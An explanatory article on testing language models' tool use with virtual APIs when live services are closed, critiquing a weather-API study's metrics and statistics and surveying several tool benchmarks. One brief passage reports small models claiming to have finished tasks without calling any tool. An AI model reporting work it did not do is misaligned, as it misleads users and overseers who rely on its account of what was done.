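# Testing how language models use tools when the real APIs are closed: virtual APIs and what they show

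## What is a virtual API, and why are the real ones closed to evaluators?

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations through which one program requests data or actions from another. A weather website uses one to fetch a forecast, and a booking page uses one to reserve a seat. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and cannot look up today's temperature or move a meeting on their own. Developers therefore connect them to APIs. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the model continues using the result.

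Evaluators need an API to test how well a model uses one, but the real system, the *live service*, is often unavailable. Its data may be secret, its accounts private or its software under licence. Evaluators then write or build an imitation, called a *virtual API*. Some virtual APIs are only written descriptions of operations that nobody has implemented. Others are working programs with databases.

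### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for the list of public holidays in Japan next year. The example comes from Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *ToolAlpaca*, a project that taught small language models to use tools. Along with the request, the model receives a *specification*, the written description of the API: its names, purposes, parameters, types and the form of its replies. Developers usually write specifications in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values. A shortened one for the holiday service could look like this:

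```json
{
  "name": "getHolidays",
  "description": "List the public holidays of a country in a given year",
  "parameters": {
    "country": {"type": "string", "required": true},
    "year": {"type": "integer", "required": true}
  },
  "returns": "a list of dates and holiday names"
}
```

The model responds with a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments. Here it names `getHolidays` and supplies `{"country": "Japan", "year": 2024}`, having worked out the year from the user's words "next year". The software around the model, called the *harness*, sends the call to the service and adds the reply to the text the model is working from. The reply starts with status code 200, the web's usual signal that a request succeeded, followed by the holidays. The model then gives the user the list in a sentence or two.

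Tang and colleagues had ChatGPT write the specification from a short introduction found on the internet. ChatGPT also wrote the reply, so no real holiday service was involved. The example can show that the model produced a sensible call, but not that a real calendar service would have accepted it or returned those dates.

A model can go wrong at several points when using tools. It has to judge whether to call a tool at all, because some requests need none and others exceed what the tools can do. For requests the tools can't fulfil, *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) supplies an extra function named "Finish by Giving Up". Other requests leave out a detail that the call requires, and the model should then ask the user for it.

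Choosing an operation is easy when the specification lists three and much harder when it lists hundreds. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a search operation. The model reduces the request to a few keywords, and the software returns the description closest to them in meaning. Two years later, *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had models search among 527 tools and traced nearly half of all failures to the search. Those tools ran on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

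After choosing an operation, the model must fill in the arguments. Many requests take several calls in the right order. To cancel a meeting, for instance, the model may first have to look up the meeting's identifier. Finally, it must read the replies correctly and base its answer on them.

A model can do well on one of these abilities and badly on another. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi-k2.5 simulated workplace tasks and scored each ability separately. The model generally followed the intended sequence of steps, averaging 4.08 out of 5, but made only about 60% of the required calls correctly. It averaged 3.7 out of 5 for making claims that the tools' replies supported. Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the scenarios and simulated both the tools and the user, so the scores are better evidence that a model's abilities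 can differ than of how good it is at any one of them.

Evaluators who report a single success rate lose this information. Li and colleagues kept some of it by splitting their test into three sets of dialogues. In 214 dialogues, the model already has the specifications it needs; in 50, it must search for each operation; and in another 50, it must also plan a chain of calls.

### Why the live services are out of reach

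In *Enhancing the Capabilities of Large Language Models for API calls through Knowledge Graphs*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) wrote virtual meteorological APIs to test a system because many of the real ones in China were closed for data security. The paper gives this reason in half a sentence and doesn't name any service that refused them access.

Official documents partly support these claims. The China Meteorological Administration's *风云气象卫星数据管理办法（试行）* (2018), trial rules for data from the Fengyun weather satellites, restrict one class of data to internal use. This class includes raw instrument packets and all data from experimental payloads, and only the organisations that develop the satellites and payloads may have it.

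Foreign organisations that collect or use weather data in China face further rules. They must cooperate with Chinese organisations and need permission for every observation station, according to InforMEA's summary of the regulation, *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Meteorological Observation and Data* (2022). China Daily reports that the weather administration issued the rules jointly with the Ministry of State Security and the state secrets agency. The Ministry of State Security investigated more than 3,000 foreign-linked weather stations, according to Zhuang's *Beijing's top spy agency cracks down on illegal foreign weather stations*. In May 2026 it warned about small devices that automatically send readings and exact coordinates to servers abroad, as MLex reports in *China warns illegal weather-data transfers abroad threaten national security* (2026).

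These restrictions are not a general ban. Yang and colleagues work for the Inspur Group in Jinan, so the rules for foreigners do not explain their difficulty. Some of the data is also open. The China Meteorological Administration's *中国气候数据产品国际共享目录（第一批）* (2025), a catalogue of climate products available to international users, includes Chinese station records going back to 1951. The catalogue covers temperature, precipitation, humidity, wind and pressure, which are most of the quantities in the virtual weather APIs. An evaluator could now check the content of some imitation replies against real measurements, though this would not show how the closed APIs behave.

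An assistant that reads someone's Slack messages has to log in as that person, and a researcher can hardly publish those messages with the test. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) say that open tests of tools for personal applications are impossible because the tools are tied to individual accounts. They set up their own test accounts and used them to build imitations that other people can run.

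The difficulty extends well beyond messaging and social media. Most MCP servers require either a connection to a third-party service or a key, which is a code the provider issues to each customer. Mo and colleagues started with 5,588 server listings and had 70 servers left after removing those that depended on keys and then those that were poorly implemented.

In chip design, the obstacle is contractual. A circuit designer needs licensed simulation software and the manufacturer's process design kit, a confidential description of the components that a particular chip factory (a *foundry*) can make. Designers get the kit only under a non-disclosure agreement. *SABLE* (Li and Kim, 2026) therefore lists what must never reach a model running on an outside company's computers: the contents of the kit, proprietary details of the circuit, file paths on the host machine and the state of the licensed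 tools. Li and Kim kept the real software and put a filter between it and the model, which is a good alternative to a virtual API, but only for people who hold the licences.

Providers' terms can also limit what a tester may publish. Synopsys' *Terms and Conditions* forbids the chip-design company's customers to "disclose the results of any benchmarking of the Hardware", even results they obtained without its help. The clause covers equipment, not design programs, and does not mention language models. It restricts only disclosure, so a customer could still run a benchmark privately.

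Testers have good reasons to avoid some services even when they have access to them, and one is cost. In Microsoft's *How to test agent skills without hitting real APIs* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz, a developer advocate at the company, describes a modest evaluation of 50 scenarios, 3 models and 5 repetitions of each. Every scenario needs at least one call, so the evaluation makes at least 750 calls, and the developer pays for them again each time they adjust a prompt.

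The other reason is that test calls can do damage. Reading data is harmless, but a call that changes or deletes a record alters the real data. The next run then starts from different data, so its score can't be compared with the last one. Colleagues who edit the same records can also change the score. Mastykarz describes a risk and reports no actual accident, and an owner with a backup can restore a deleted record. Other actions can't be undone, such as sending a message that a customer has already read.

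The tester's remedy is a small program that intercepts the model's calls and answers them from a file of sample data, which resets on every run. The calls still use the real web address, because a local one would change the text the model sees, and the test would no longer match what users will get.

How well evaluators can check a virtual API against the real one depends on why the real one is closed. A company that avoids its own live service because of the cost can still pay for a few dozen calls, enough to compare the two. A team with test accounts can record how an application responds. Outsiders who can't access secret data can do neither, and only the holder of the data can tell whether their virtual API is any good.

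### Closed services and unstable ones

The early work on virtual APIs, in 2023, aimed to test and train models, not to imitate closed services. Li and colleagues wanted a test that would give the same result twice. Engineers spent 98 person-days programming 73 APIs. Those that store information use databases, and those that search for outside information return fixed results. Annotators wrote 314 dialogues containing 753 calls. Tang and colleagues wanted cheap training material. They took names and brief introductions from a public list of more than 1,400 APIs and let ChatGPT invent the rest, which produced 3,938 examples covering over 400 tools without one call to a real service. Qin and colleagues also wanted training material, but with real replies. They gathered 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and made 469,585 calls to them to build a collection they named ToolBench.

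ToolBench soon had problems because the services kept changing. Qin and colleagues had already discarded more than two thirds of the 53,190 APIs they first found, many of which were badly maintained. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 44.4% of new calls to the remaining APIs succeeded. Most of the other calls returned errors, and some failed because they lacked authorisation. Mo and colleagues later wrote that the other 55.6% of the APIs were "no longer available", which is slightly too strong, since some errors came from faults in ToolBench's own copy of the documentation. The models' scores fell markedly when Guo and colleagues deliberately disabled a growing share of the working tools, up to half of them.

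The solution was a virtual API server that stores about 165,000 replies. When a call matches one of them, the server returns that reply. Otherwise it tries the live service. If that fails, a language model writes a reply, using the documentation and up to five genuine replies as a guide.

Recording replies works because the services were once open. An *unstable* service is public but changes, breaks or disappears, and researchers can record its replies while it is available. They have no replies to record from a *closed* service, so a language model that imitates it must rely on the documentation, or on someone's guess at the documentation if that is secret too. Yang and colleagues, for example, based their weather APIs on the published documentation of other organisations' APIs and datasets.

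Much of the literature on simulated tools covers unstable services or tools that researchers simulated for convenience. Somerstep and colleagues say they simulated tools for stability and a wider choice of tools. Even if a simulator closely matches an unstable service, that is weak evidence that it can imitate a closed one, because it would have no real replies from the closed service as a guide.

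A public service can later start to require authorisation. Anyone without it then loses access, and earlier recordings may be the best remaining evidence of how the service behaved.

### Levels of imitation

Virtual APIs also differ in how much of a service they reproduce. This depends largely on the *backend*, which is whatever produces the reply to a call, and on whether the virtual API has *state*, which is stored data that calls can read or change. If a model adds a meeting to a calendar with state, the calendar will then show it, whereas a calendar without state may confirm the meeting but still return an empty page.

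Without replies, an evaluator can check which operation the model chooses and what arguments it passes, but not how it reads a reply. Chains of calls are also hard to test, because a later call often takes its arguments from the reply to an earlier one. Many systems combine levels. For example, Guo and colleagues mix stored replies with model-written ones, and Li and colleagues mix stored search results with working databases.

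| Level | What answers a call | Example | What it lets one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | Nothing | The weather APIs of Yang and colleagues | Whether the model picks a suitable operation and fills in the arguments |
| Stored replies | Recorded replies, matched to the call | The search results of Li and colleagues | Whether the model also reads replies correctly, as long as its calls are among those stored |
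| Replies written by a model | A language model working from the specification | The holiday service of Tang and colleagues | How the model handles chains of calls that nobody foresaw, with replies that may be wrong or inconsistent |
| Coded service with state | Ordinary code and a database | The personal applications of Wang and colleagues | Whether the model's actions leave the data as the user wanted |

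## What does the simplest such test look like?

The weather APIs that Yang and colleagues wrote for a July 2025 study appear to be only specifications, the simplest kind of virtual API. The study tested whether KG2data, their system for answering questions about weather data by calling APIs, makes the right call more often than two simpler versions of itself.

### Writing the APIs and the tasks

Yang and colleagues drew on published documentation for their virtual APIs, but they do not list the organisations that published it. The APIs cover common weather quantities, such as temperature and radiation, and use JSON for both requests and replies.

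A language model then wrote the tasks by a method called self-instruct, in which a model sees a few examples and produces more of the same kind. Yang and colleagues gave it the API documentation and had it write two tasks for each API, with a reference answer for each. One task asks for the data plainly. The other uses a specialist's phrasing and leaves the reader to work out which data would answer it. An invented pair shows the difference:

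- Plain: "How much rain fell in Jinan on 12 July 2024?"
- Specialist: "Did the event over Jinan on 12 July 2024 qualify as a rainstorm?"

Both versions need the same daily rainfall total. The specialist version doesn't mention a total, so the system has to use the fact that forecasters class a day as a rainstorm by how much rain falls.

Yang and colleagues told the model not to put API names or other explicit hints in the tasks. If a task named the API, a system could find the right one by matching words, without understanding the request. The rule doesn't remove every clue, though. The model had access to the documentation as it wrote, so the plain tasks may have ended up with vocabulary from the documentation that real users never see. In contrast, human annotators wrote the dialogues for API-Bank.

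The model also wrote the reference answers, and Yang and colleagues do not mention having a meteorologist check them. If a reference answer is wrong, a system that makes the correct call gets no credit for it.

### Five rates from one chain of reasoning

KG2data is a ReAct agent. In ReAct, a method from 2022, a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and labels each step. Yang and colleagues inspected these steps to find out where a call went wrong. For the rainstorm question, the steps might look like this (the wording is again invented):

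| Step | What it might contain | What Yang and colleagues read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | The user is asking about a class of daily rainfall, so the daily total is needed | Intent failures |
| Action | `getDailyPrecipitation` | Name failures and hallucinations |
| Action Input | `{"city": "Jinan", "date": "2024-07-12"}` | Parameter failures |
| Observation | The result of the call | Accuracy |

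Each of the five rates is a count divided by the total number of API calls:

- **Intent failure:** the agent misreads what the user wants.
- **Name failure:** the agent calls a real API that does not suit the task, or calls none at all.
- **Parameter failure:** the agent supplies the wrong arguments.
- **Hallucination:** the agent calls an API that does not exist.
- **Accuracy:** the share of calls that are correct, judged by whether the API at the Observation step is a valid one for the task.

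A program can detect some of these errors. It can find a hallucinated API just by comparing the name in the Action step with the list of APIs. Deciding whether a written thought misreads the user's intent takes judgement, and Yang and colleagues do not say who made that judgement or by what rule.

"Hallucination" has a narrow meaning here, much as in *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), where it means a call to an entirely imagined tool, and incorrect use of a real API counts as an error instead. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) uses a much broader definition that includes calls to the wrong existing API and calls with invalid arguments. The version of KG2data without added knowledge hallucinated in 8.57% of calls by the narrow definition, but the broad one could bring that to nearly 23%. Hallucination rates from different papers therefore can't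 be compared without checking the definitions first.

### Three versions of one system

All three systems use the same kind of agent and differ in the background knowledge it receives.

KG2data has a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts in which each link joins two things by a named relation, such as "rainstorm – is a class of – daily rainfall". To build it, Yang and colleagues had a language model split a collection of meteorological texts into pieces and extract the entities and relations. An algorithm then grouped related entities and, with help from experts, removed redundant links. The graph connects meteorologists' terms to the datasets that hold the matching measurements. In principle this suits the specialist tasks, since the agent can follow the links from "rainstorm" to rainfall data.

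RAG2data replaces the graph with a *vector database* built from the same data, which stores passages of text as lists of numbers that represent their meaning and returns the passages closest in meaning to the question. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for giving a model retrieved text to work from.

The third system, chat2data, has neither. Its prompt contains only what Yang and colleagues call "certain functional descriptions of the API".

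The chat2data in the weather test is KG2data with its graph removed, so its score doesn't show how well the published system called Chat2Data performs. That system, from a 2024 paper by Zhao, Zhou and Li, uses retrieval, and Yang and colleagues took the RAG2data design from the same paper.

Yang and colleagues report these results. The counts in brackets are what each percentage comes to out of 70 tasks.

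| | KG2data (knowledge graph) | RAG2data (vector database) | chat2data (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent failure | 0% (0) | 8.57% (6) | 1.43% (1) |
| Name failure | 1.43% (1) | 16% (no whole count) | 7.14% (5) |
| Parameter failure | 2.86% (2) | 10% (7) | 7.14% (5) |
| Hallucination | 0% (0) | 10% (7) | 8.57% (6) |
| Accuracy | 88.57% (62) | 72.14% (no whole count) | 71.43% (50) |

KG2data did best on every measure. More surprisingly, vector retrieval hardly helped. RAG2data's accuracy is less than one point above chat2data's, and all four of its failure rates are higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that a long question makes the database return a lot of irrelevant text, which misleads the model, and that the database may return nothing useful for an indirectly worded question. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to test it, such as varying how much text the database returns.

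Yang and colleagues could have tested part of it with their existing tasks. If the graph helps because it supplies specialist knowledge, KG2data's lead should be large on the specialist tasks and small on the plain ones. They wrote the tasks in pairs to compare the two kinds, but their results table gives only overall figures.

The comparison with chat2data has another weakness. If the "certain functional descriptions" in its prompt were brief or left out some APIs, chat2data lacked information about the tools as well as the weather. It would then have had to guess API names, so its six hallucinations would be unsurprising. This is less of a problem when comparing KG2data with RAG2data, because both draw on the same material.

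### Checking the counts

Yang and colleagues say in their method section that they designed 30 virtual APIs, but in the discussion they say they tested the system with 35 APIs and 70 tasks. For the test, 35 is correct. At two tasks per API, 30 APIs would give 60 tasks, and no whole number out of 60 comes to 88.57% or 71.43%. Out of 70, these percentages correspond to 62 and 50 tasks.

RAG2data's figures, however, don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks. An accuracy of 72.14% would be 50.5 correct answers out of 70, and a name failure rate of 16% would be 11.2 failures. Averaging two runs could explain both, since 101 correct out of 140 is 72.14%, and 22 name failures out of 140 is 15.7%, which rounds to 16%. Another possible reason is that the formulas divide by calls, not tasks, and an agent may make more than one call per task. Yang and colleagues mention neither repeated runs nor the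 number of calls, so readers can't tell which explanation, if either, is right.

KG2data's four failure rates add up to 4.29%, but 11.43% of its answers were wrong. In tasks, that is three recorded failures and eight wrong answers, so at least five answers went wrong in some other way. Yang and colleagues explain that even when the agent picks the right API, the language model can leave the returned values out of its final answer.

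That explanation seems to conflict with the paper's definition of accuracy. If accuracy depended only on the API at the Observation step, an answer that went wrong later would still count as correct, so the reported figure must depend at least partly on the final answer. If all the unexplained errors are of this kind, KG2data made the right call in at least 67 of 70 tasks, or about 96%. The 88.57% would then measure how often the whole system answered correctly rather than the accuracy of its API calls, which is closer to what a user cares about.

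For RAG2data, by contrast, the failure rates add up to more than the share of wrong results (44.57% against 27.86%). Some tasks may count toward more than one failure rate, as when an agent misreads the request and picks both the wrong API and the wrong arguments. Or the agent may have recovered from a failed call and still got the right answer. Either way, the four rates do not divide the errors into separate causes.

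### How much 70 tasks can show

A score from 70 tasks is an estimate, and another 70 tasks written in the same way would give a somewhat different one. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and rates near 100%. For a proportion *p* out of *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96, it is:

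```
p + z²/(2n)  ±  z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )
----------------------------------------------
                 1 + z²/n
```

The interval is about 79% to 94% for KG2data, which got 62 of 70 correct, and about 60% to 81% for chat2data, which got 50. The difference between them is 17 points, with an interval of about 4 to 30 points if the scores are treated as coming from independent samples. KG2data is probably better, but its advantage could be very large or barely worth the work of building a graph. The 0.7-point difference between RAG2data and chat2data is too small to be meaningful with a sample of this size.

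The samples were not independent, however, because all three systems attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every system, and comparing the systems task by task removes that source of noise, which the calculation above does not. That comparison requires knowing which tasks each system got right, but Yang and colleagues publish only totals.

The totals still limit how much the two systems' failures could overlap. KG2data failed 8 tasks and chat2data failed 20. If all 8 are among the 20, the graph fixed 12 failures and caused none. If the systems failed on entirely different tasks, the graph fixed 20 failures and caused 8. McNemar's exact test, which uses only the tasks where two systems differ, gives a *p*-value of about 0.0005 in the first case and 0.036 in the second. (The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were equally good.) Both are below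 the customary 0.05, so the difference is statistically significant whatever the overlap was.

But the test assumes that the 70 tasks are independent, and they come in pairs that need the same API. If an API's description is confusing, a system may well fail both tasks, and the second failure adds little information. In the worst case, a system always passes or fails both tasks together, so there are really only 35 items, of which KG2data got 31 right and chat2data 25. The interval for the difference, again treating the systems' scores as independent, then widens to between −2 and 35 points, which includes zero. The effective number of items is somewhere between 35 and 70. With results for each task, one could estimate it by repeatedly drawing APIs at random, with both their tasks, and recalculating the difference each time.

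Yang and colleagues report that all of KG2data's advantages over RAG2data are significant at the 0.05 level. Against chat2data, its advantages in accuracy and hallucination are significant at 0.05, but its advantage in name failures is significant only at 0.1. They found no significant difference in intent or parameter failures. They do not name the test they used or say whether it took the pairs into account.

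All these intervals apply only to tasks that the same model would write about similar APIs. They do not account for the difference between those tasks and the questions real forecasters, farmers or engineers would ask. Even 7,000 tasks of this kind would not reduce the uncertainty from that difference.

### The model, the replies and the source of the method

Yang and colleagues never name the language model that drives the three systems, so no one can repeat the test exactly. The omission also makes the main result harder to interpret, because a stronger model may already be able to relate rainstorms, gales or cold waves to the underlying measurements, and would then gain less from the graph. Yang and colleagues expect better models to improve the system. Readers also can't tell whether the model that wrote the tasks answered them too. If it did, its own phrasing may have been unusually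 easy for it to interpret.

It is also unclear what the virtual APIs returned. The agent's Observation step is supposed to contain the result of the call, and KG2data's tools extract fields from that result and process them. Yang and colleagues give the JSON format but don't describe a server, stored measurements or a model that supplied the replies. The language model may have produced the observations itself. Without knowing where the replies came from, one can't judge how the systems handled them, and the five or more errors KG2data made after choosing an API were errors in handling replies.

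Yang and colleagues cite *OpsEval* by Liu, Pei and colleagues (2023) as the source of both the idea of virtual APIs and the five rates, but that paper contains neither. *OpsEval* tests what language models know about running IT systems, using 7,184 multiple-choice questions and 1,736 questions with written answers. Liu and colleagues scored the written answers by word overlap with a reference and by marks from GPT-4 and human experts. No model in their test calls an API. The citation is probably a mistake, and it leaves the exact scoring rules without a traceable source.

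*OpsEval* resembles the weather study in that its subject matter is mostly confidential. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by recruiting ten companies that each contributed a little material, and by having at least two industry experts review each portion of the questions. Yang and colleagues could have used a similar review, since a few meteorologists could have read the 70 tasks in an afternoon and marked any that no colleague would ask for.

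### From the virtual APIs to a weather service

The study's best evidence is its comparison of three system designs. All three used the same APIs and tasks, and presumably the same model, so a badly written specification or a wrong reference answer would tend to lower all their scores. On these tasks, the system with a knowledge graph gave more correct answers than the same system without one, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. Yang and colleagues also call KG2data more robust to changes in the prompt, but they report no experiment that changed the prompts.

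Faults in the imitation, however, directly affect the 88.57% score. Yang and colleagues chose the tools' names and descriptions themselves, and they recommend wording both so that a language model recognises them easily. A closed weather archive that has grown over decades may have cryptic station codes and several near-identical rainfall products. It may also reject a request because the user lacks permission or has asked for too many years at once. Any of these would probably lower the score, but the study does not show by how much. An organisation that holds such an archive could find out with little effort by rewriting the 70 tasks for its own APIs and running the three systems on them.

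## How are the specifications and tasks written?

Yang and colleagues give a few sentences on how they wrote their weather APIs and tasks. Other projects have published their procedures in detail, some with the prompts for the models that did the writing. In general, evaluators choose the operations, write the specifications, invent data, write requests, determine the correct answers and have people check the result.

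Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could answer questions from a hospital's laboratory records, which privacy rules keep closed. Hospital staff use such records to find a patient, look up the code for a test and read its results. The evaluator therefore chooses three operations: `findPatient`, `listTestCodes` and `findLabResults`. None of them changes a record. The specification of the last one might be:

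```json
{
  "name": "findLabResults",
  "description": "Return one patient's results for one test, newest first",
  "parameters": {
    "patient_id": {"type": "string", "required": true},
    "test_code": {"type": "string", "required": true},
    "from_date": {"type": "date", "required": false},
    "to_date": {"type": "date", "required": false},
    "status": {"type": "string", "required": false,
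               "allowed": ["final", "preliminary", "any"], "default": "final"},
    "limit": {"type": "integer", "required": false,
              "default": 5, "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20}
  },
  "returns": "a list of results with value, unit, time and status",
  "errors": ["unknown patient", "unknown test code", "date range over 366 days"]
}
```

The constraints give a model chances to make mistakes. If it requests two years of results, the API returns an error. If it leaves out `status`, the API returns only final results, and the model misses a preliminary one from this morning.

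### Where specifications come from

The most direct source is the public documentation of a real product. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses such documentation to imitate about 500 operations from 47 business applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The imitations keep the required fields, the common errors and the way the real services split long lists into pages, but leave out logins. Shepard and Salimans both work at Zapier, a company that connects such applications to each other.

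In the benchmark's disclaimer, Zapier states that the specifications are the property of their owners, that it uses them for research under fair use, and that none of the companies has endorsed the benchmark. It adds that the simulated applications do not reproduce "exact production behavior". Fair use is a defence in American copyright law that courts apply case by case, so the disclaimer is Zapier's position and doesn't amount to permission. Someone who copied a closed product from confidential documentation would probably find this defence harder to make.

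A model can also write the specifications, with people correcting them. For *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o invented 579 operations in ten domains, including banking, insurance and healthcare. People then compared the parameters with the conventions of real APIs, cleared up ambiguous descriptions and standardised the names. The results are quite bare. The sample operation, `getAccountBalance`, has a one-line description and a single parameter, `accountID`, with no type or constraints. Song and colleagues say that a model must choose among as many as 115 operations, but their largest domain has 100 and healthcare has only 20. (115 is the number of banking questions.)

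*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) converts existing databases into tools. It starts with BIRD-SQL, a public collection of databases with human-written questions. Each question comes with a query that answers it, written in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program breaks each query into steps and turns each step into a tool call. For example, a query that filters schools by two conditions and then reads one column becomes two calls to `filter_data` and one to `retrieve_data`.

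The 2,513 tools were made from 11 databases and come in three versions. The first has seven general tools. The second turns each option of a general tool into a separate tool, such as `select_data_equal_to`, for a total of 1,256. A language model wrote the third version, which has 1,250 web operations for 1,257 questions, so nearly every tool answers only one question. Ten models, mostly from 2024, completed between 7% and 47% of the tasks. Letting models see each reply before making the next call raised the best result to 50%.

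This method's main advantage is that the reference answers come from working queries. Elder and colleagues kept a question only if the tool calls returned the same result as the SQL. A hospital that logs its staff's queries could convert its own database this way, though someone would have to write the questions. But the queries in BIRD-SQL only read data, so the current method can't test whether a model changes records correctly.

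Some developers use models to generate whole suites of applications. In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 65 applications with 1,062 operations from a list of twelve domains, for less than $6. A program checks that each specification has well-defined parameters and a valid reply format, and the model rewrites any that fail. The prompt specifies ten standard account operations for every application, such as signing up, logging in and resetting a password. If the model included them all, they make up 650 of the 1,062 operations, and each application has on average only about six of its own.

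In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 73,883 tools in 100 fields. A model divides each field into sub-domains, each sub-domain into tasks and each task into tools. In their example, financial trading leads to options strategies, then to calculating implied volatility (the volatility that would explain an option's market price), and finally to a calculator based on the Black–Scholes formula. The calculator's specification looks professional and lists six error messages. But the calculator takes volatility as an input and returns a price, so a model could find the implied volatility only by trying values until the price matched. It also rejects negative interest rates, which Japan and the euro area had for years. A program that checks the format would miss both problems, though a trader would probably notice them.

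Both suites are mainly for training models, where a few odd tools among thousands probably do little harm. In a test with only a few dozen tools, a few odd ones could noticeably change the score.

### How finely to divide the functions

The evaluator could merge the three hospital operations into one tool, `labRecords`, with a parameter for the action to take, or split `findLabResults` into a separate tool for each blood test. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. It has 81 tasks in nine domains, including smart homes, warehouses and healthcare, and divides the same functions into tools in four ways. Nine models small enough to run on local hardware attempted every task three times with each set of tools.

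| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10, one for each operation | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, one for each kind of task | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, one for reading and one for changing | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 for everything | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models had their highest completion rate with four tools. With a single tool, the models often claimed to have finished when they had called no tool, or tried tool names they had apparently memorised in training.

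The length of the correct solution also changes with the tool set, so the number of tools may not fully explain the results. Preparing a smart home for the night takes eight calls with the finest tools, three with the set of four, and five with either of the coarser sets. The four-tool set may have done well partly because each of its tools does more in a single call, which shortens the solution and leaves fewer chances for error.

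The choice of tools also affects larger models. Shepard and Salimans ran their tasks with the raw API specifications and again with Zapier's own versions of the operations, which they think are easier for models to process. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8%, and to 14.3% when it had only the tools that each task required. Evaluators who imitate a closed service should therefore divide its operations into tools the same way the service does, even if that division is awkward, because changing it would probably change the score.

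### Inventing the data

The evaluator also invents two patients for the virtual hospital, both called Maria Keller. The first, P204417, is on ward 3. Her final potassium result from yesterday was 4.1 mmol/L, and her preliminary result from this morning was 5.9 mmol/L. The second, P204471, went home last week. The shared name and similar patient numbers test whether a model takes the first match it finds.

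AutomationBench contains many decoys. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event at 2 p.m., and the model must check a policy in a spreadsheet to see which has priority. Another Zoom meeting at the same hour is already labeled "rescheduled". A second calendar event mentions 2 p.m. in its description but takes place at another time. An outside partner has also sent an email asking for priority, but under the policy the model should ignore this request.

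Decoys make a test harder, but more realistic only if people encounter them at work. Patients who share a name are a familiar problem in hospitals, but it is less clear how often an office worker faces all those traps in one afternoon.

### Writing the requests

Many evaluators start from the specification and ask what a user could want from each operation, as Yang and colleagues did for the weather tasks. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, tested how well models write code that calls Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. They first looked for real examples in public code, but programmers' comments rarely explained a call well enough to serve as a task, and the examples would not have covered every operation. So they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the full specifications and had it write one task for each of the 395 operations.

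This method covers everything the API can do, including rarely used operations, but it doesn't show what users ask for most. A model that chooses freely may also keep picking the same few operations. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues selected each application with a probability proportional to 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of tasks that already use it. An application with nine tasks is a tenth as likely to be selected as one with none. They also set quotas for difficulty, for reading and changing data, and for the number of applications in a task. A model acting as judge rejected 69% of the 82,352 tasks they generated, because the tasks were impossible, were badly formed or didn't fit their quota.

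Other evaluators choose the calls first and write the request afterwards. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this order makes the request and the call match better. Castellani and colleagues use it for long tasks. A model proposes a plausible chain of tools, then writes a small task and the correct call for each step. The model combines the steps into a single request only after an agent has carried out every one, which provides evidence that the whole task is possible.

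The combined request can sound unnatural, however. In one of their examples, a customer returns two products with defective screens. The request gives the steps in roughly the order of the eight tools and supplies the name of the email template and the accounting code. It also states the refund, $649.48, which one of the eight tools is meant to calculate, so a model could get that amount right by copying it.

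Shepard and Salimans collected the outlines of workflows that customers had described when sending negative feedback about Zapier's AI agents, without the customers' data. They grouped similar ones, had models from three companies write tasks based on them, and then made the easy tasks harder. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on these tasks in April 2026, at 9.9%. Because they selected for difficulty twice, this score doesn't measure what share of ordinary office work the model could do. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

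### Taking details out

A request that contains every argument tests little more than whether the model can copy. To make the model look things up, the evaluator removes details that the tools can supply. The hospital request might start as "Get the results of test K for patient P204417 with status 'any'." A more natural version is "Has Maria Keller on ward 3 had a new potassium result since yesterday?" The model now has to find her identifier and the code for potassium, and work out that a new result might still be preliminary.

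Lee and colleagues had a model rewrite their requests. One original request listed the agent's steps in 402 characters: go through all expenses and payments outside any group, check the comments on each, and count the people who wrote them. The new version is an 85-character question about how many unique people have commented on those expenses and payments, so the agent has to work out the steps itself.

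In AutomationBench, the details missing from a request are in the applications' data. One request is to create a task for a fire drill, using the latest unread email from the facilities team for the due date and tag. Two later emails from the same team look relevant, but one is a draft and the other is out of date. The instruction to ignore both kinds is in a spreadsheet, and the mailbox also holds 30 unrelated emails.

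To check that the tasks were still possible, Shepard and Salimans wrote hints that name the operations to call and give clues about the parameters, but not their values. Small models such as Haiku scored around 80–100% with the hints, while Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% without them. Small models therefore seem to struggle mostly with working out what to look up and where, and much less with making the calls.

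A request becomes incomplete if the evaluator removes information that no tool can supply. Greenstein and colleagues do this to create requests that a model should not act on yet. They write a complete call, leave one or more of its required arguments out of the request, and record what they left out.

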